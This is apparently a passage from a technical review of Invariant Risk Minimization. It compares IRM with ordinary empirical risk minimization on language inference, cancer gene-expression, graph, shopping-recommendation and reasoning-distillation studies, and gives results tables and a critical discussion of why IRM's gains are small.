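*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Models often take shortcuts, such as predicting a contradiction when the second sentence contains a negation, or an implication when the two sentences share many words.

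The experiments moved from artificial to natural data in three stages, each with two training environments. In the first, each "sentence" was one or two letters long, and an added letter served as the bias. The second added an artificial marker to real sentences and used BERT, a large pretrained language model. The third used the biases already present in two large collections of sentence pairs. The table gives the scores on test examples where the bias points to the wrong answer.

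| Data and bias | ERM | IRM | Gain from IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, added letter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences, added marker | 79.2 | 83.5 | 4.3 |
| Real sentences, wording of the second sentence | 62.6 | 65.1 | 2.5 |
| Real sentences, shared words | 62.7 | 64.1 | 1.5 |

The last row gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, and the other rows give accuracy. The gain in the last row is smaller than the variation between runs with different random starting points. IRM also lost 1 to 6 points on ordinary examples and on examples where the bias was helpful.

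The number of inputs and the size of the model both grew greatly between the first row and the second, but Dranker and colleagues never varied either one on its own. Other changes could explain much of the smaller gain. In the letters problem, the bias predicted the label better in training than the true relationship did, so ERM relied on it completely. In the real sentences, the marker was right 80% of the time on average, but a model trained without it was right about 90% of the time. ERM therefore gained less from relying on the marker, which left less for IRM to correct. Even so, IRM closed only about 44% of the gap between ERM and the model trained without the marker.

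The environments were also less reliable in the final stage. With an artificial marker, the researchers could set the strength of the bias exactly. For natural biases, they trained a second model that was given only the biased information, such as the second sentence alone, and used its predictions to sort the examples into environments. Any mistakes by this model reduced the difference between the environments. Its predictions were less confident for shared words, the bias on which IRM gained least.

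Dranker and colleagues then varied the share of examples affected by the bias, the strength of the bias, and the amount of training data, none of which depends on dimension. IRM tended to beat ERM when all three were high. With the natural biases and smaller training sets, ERM did better. Some IRM runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy even on the training data, which resembles the trap at the zero predictor in the one-covariate problem.

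IRM did no better than ERM on one of two independent test collections designed to expose shortcuts, and did worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suspect that these collections contain biases other than those that varied between the training environments. IRM cannot detect a bias that stays the same across all the training environments.

### Nearly a thousand genes

Gene-expression data have many covariates and few samples. In *IC2Bert*, Park, Kim and Jiang (2025) predicted which cancer patients would respond to immune checkpoint drugs, which help the immune system attack tumours. They used the activity of 983 genes in 1,214 patients from 13 cohorts, and tested on each cohort in turn. They mainly aimed to evaluate a new model, and IRM was one of six baselines designed to work on new cohorts without further training.

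They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random responder above a random non-responder, so guessing gives 0.5. They report overall scores of 0.636 for IRM and 0.630 for an ordinary neural network. Taking the simple average of their 13 cohort scores reverses the order, with 0.615 for IRM and 0.622 for the ordinary network. IRM was ahead in six cohorts and behind in seven. The other five baselines of the same kind scored between 0.632 and 0.639 overall. These differences mean little because each cohort's test set had between 5 and 60 patients.

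Park and colleagues report 0.781 for their own model, but they also trained it on labelled patients from the test cohort. Without those patients, it scored 0.518.

The training portions of all 13 cohorts together contain 971 patients, fewer than the number of genes, so even a linear model could usually fit their labels exactly, and a perfect fit should make the IRM penalty vanish. But the study used a high number of genes throughout, so it cannot show that dimension caused the poor result.

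There may also have been few invariant relationships for IRM to find. The cohorts covered different cancers and drugs, and laboratories had processed the samples differently. Park and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 22 of 37 published gene signatures kept a significant association with response across cancers. If the genes that predict response differ between cancers, a predictor that is optimal in every cohort may predict poorly. Comparing results with 10, 100 and 983 genes from the same patients would help to separate these explanations.

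### Graphs, shopping and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use IRM mostly as a baseline or a starting point for other methods. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on graphs, which represent things such as molecules as nodes joined by links. In 13 tests covering molecules, text, images and artificial graphs, IRM beat ERM on seven and lost on six. Its gains were at most 1.2 points, while its largest losses were 5.9 points, on two tests where the molecules differed in size. On average, IRM scored 1.1 points lower than ERM.

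Qiu and colleagues attribute such losses to environment labels, because dividing the data by a property such as size may produce groups that do not correspond to any real change in the spurious relationships. Their method needs data from several environments but no environment labels, and it had the highest score on 11 of the 13 tests.

The shopping recommender of Cai and colleagues treats viewing, adding to a cart and buying as environments, and it shows how much the choice of environments can matter. When they removed its penalty on the variance of the losses, the share of users whose next purchase was among the top ten suggestions fell by 6% to 12% in relative terms, depending on the data set. This is evidence for the variance penalty rather than for IRMv1, and they report that the variance penalty consistently gave better recommendations than two gradient-based versions of IRM.

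On one data set, though, leaving out the cart data improved the same measure by 22%. Only 0.1% of purchases in that data set had a matching cart record, so the cart data were mostly noise, and including them as an environment hurt performance more than the penalty improved it.

The most favourable recent result comes from language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. The stronger model rewrote each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure, and the four subjects served as environments. The table gives accuracy on problems unlike those in training.

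| Benchmark | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | Plain averaging over the four subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| ReClor | 70.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| MATH, across subjects | 58.4 | 60.8 | – |

IRM beat ERM by 2.4 to 4.0 points, but each pass through the data took 3.8 hours, compared with 2.3 for ERM. Training adjusted 83 million parameters, so IRM can beat ERM even when the model is large.

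The last column makes it doubtful that the invariance penalty produced this gain. It comes from a test in which Cheng and colleagues turned off the main part of their own method and averaged the updates from the four subjects, which is close to ordinary training on the rewritten problems. Averaging beat IRM by about six points on all three benchmarks where they tried it. ERM's scores are close to those of a version trained on a single subject, so IRM's lead over ERM may come from more varied training data instead of the penalty.
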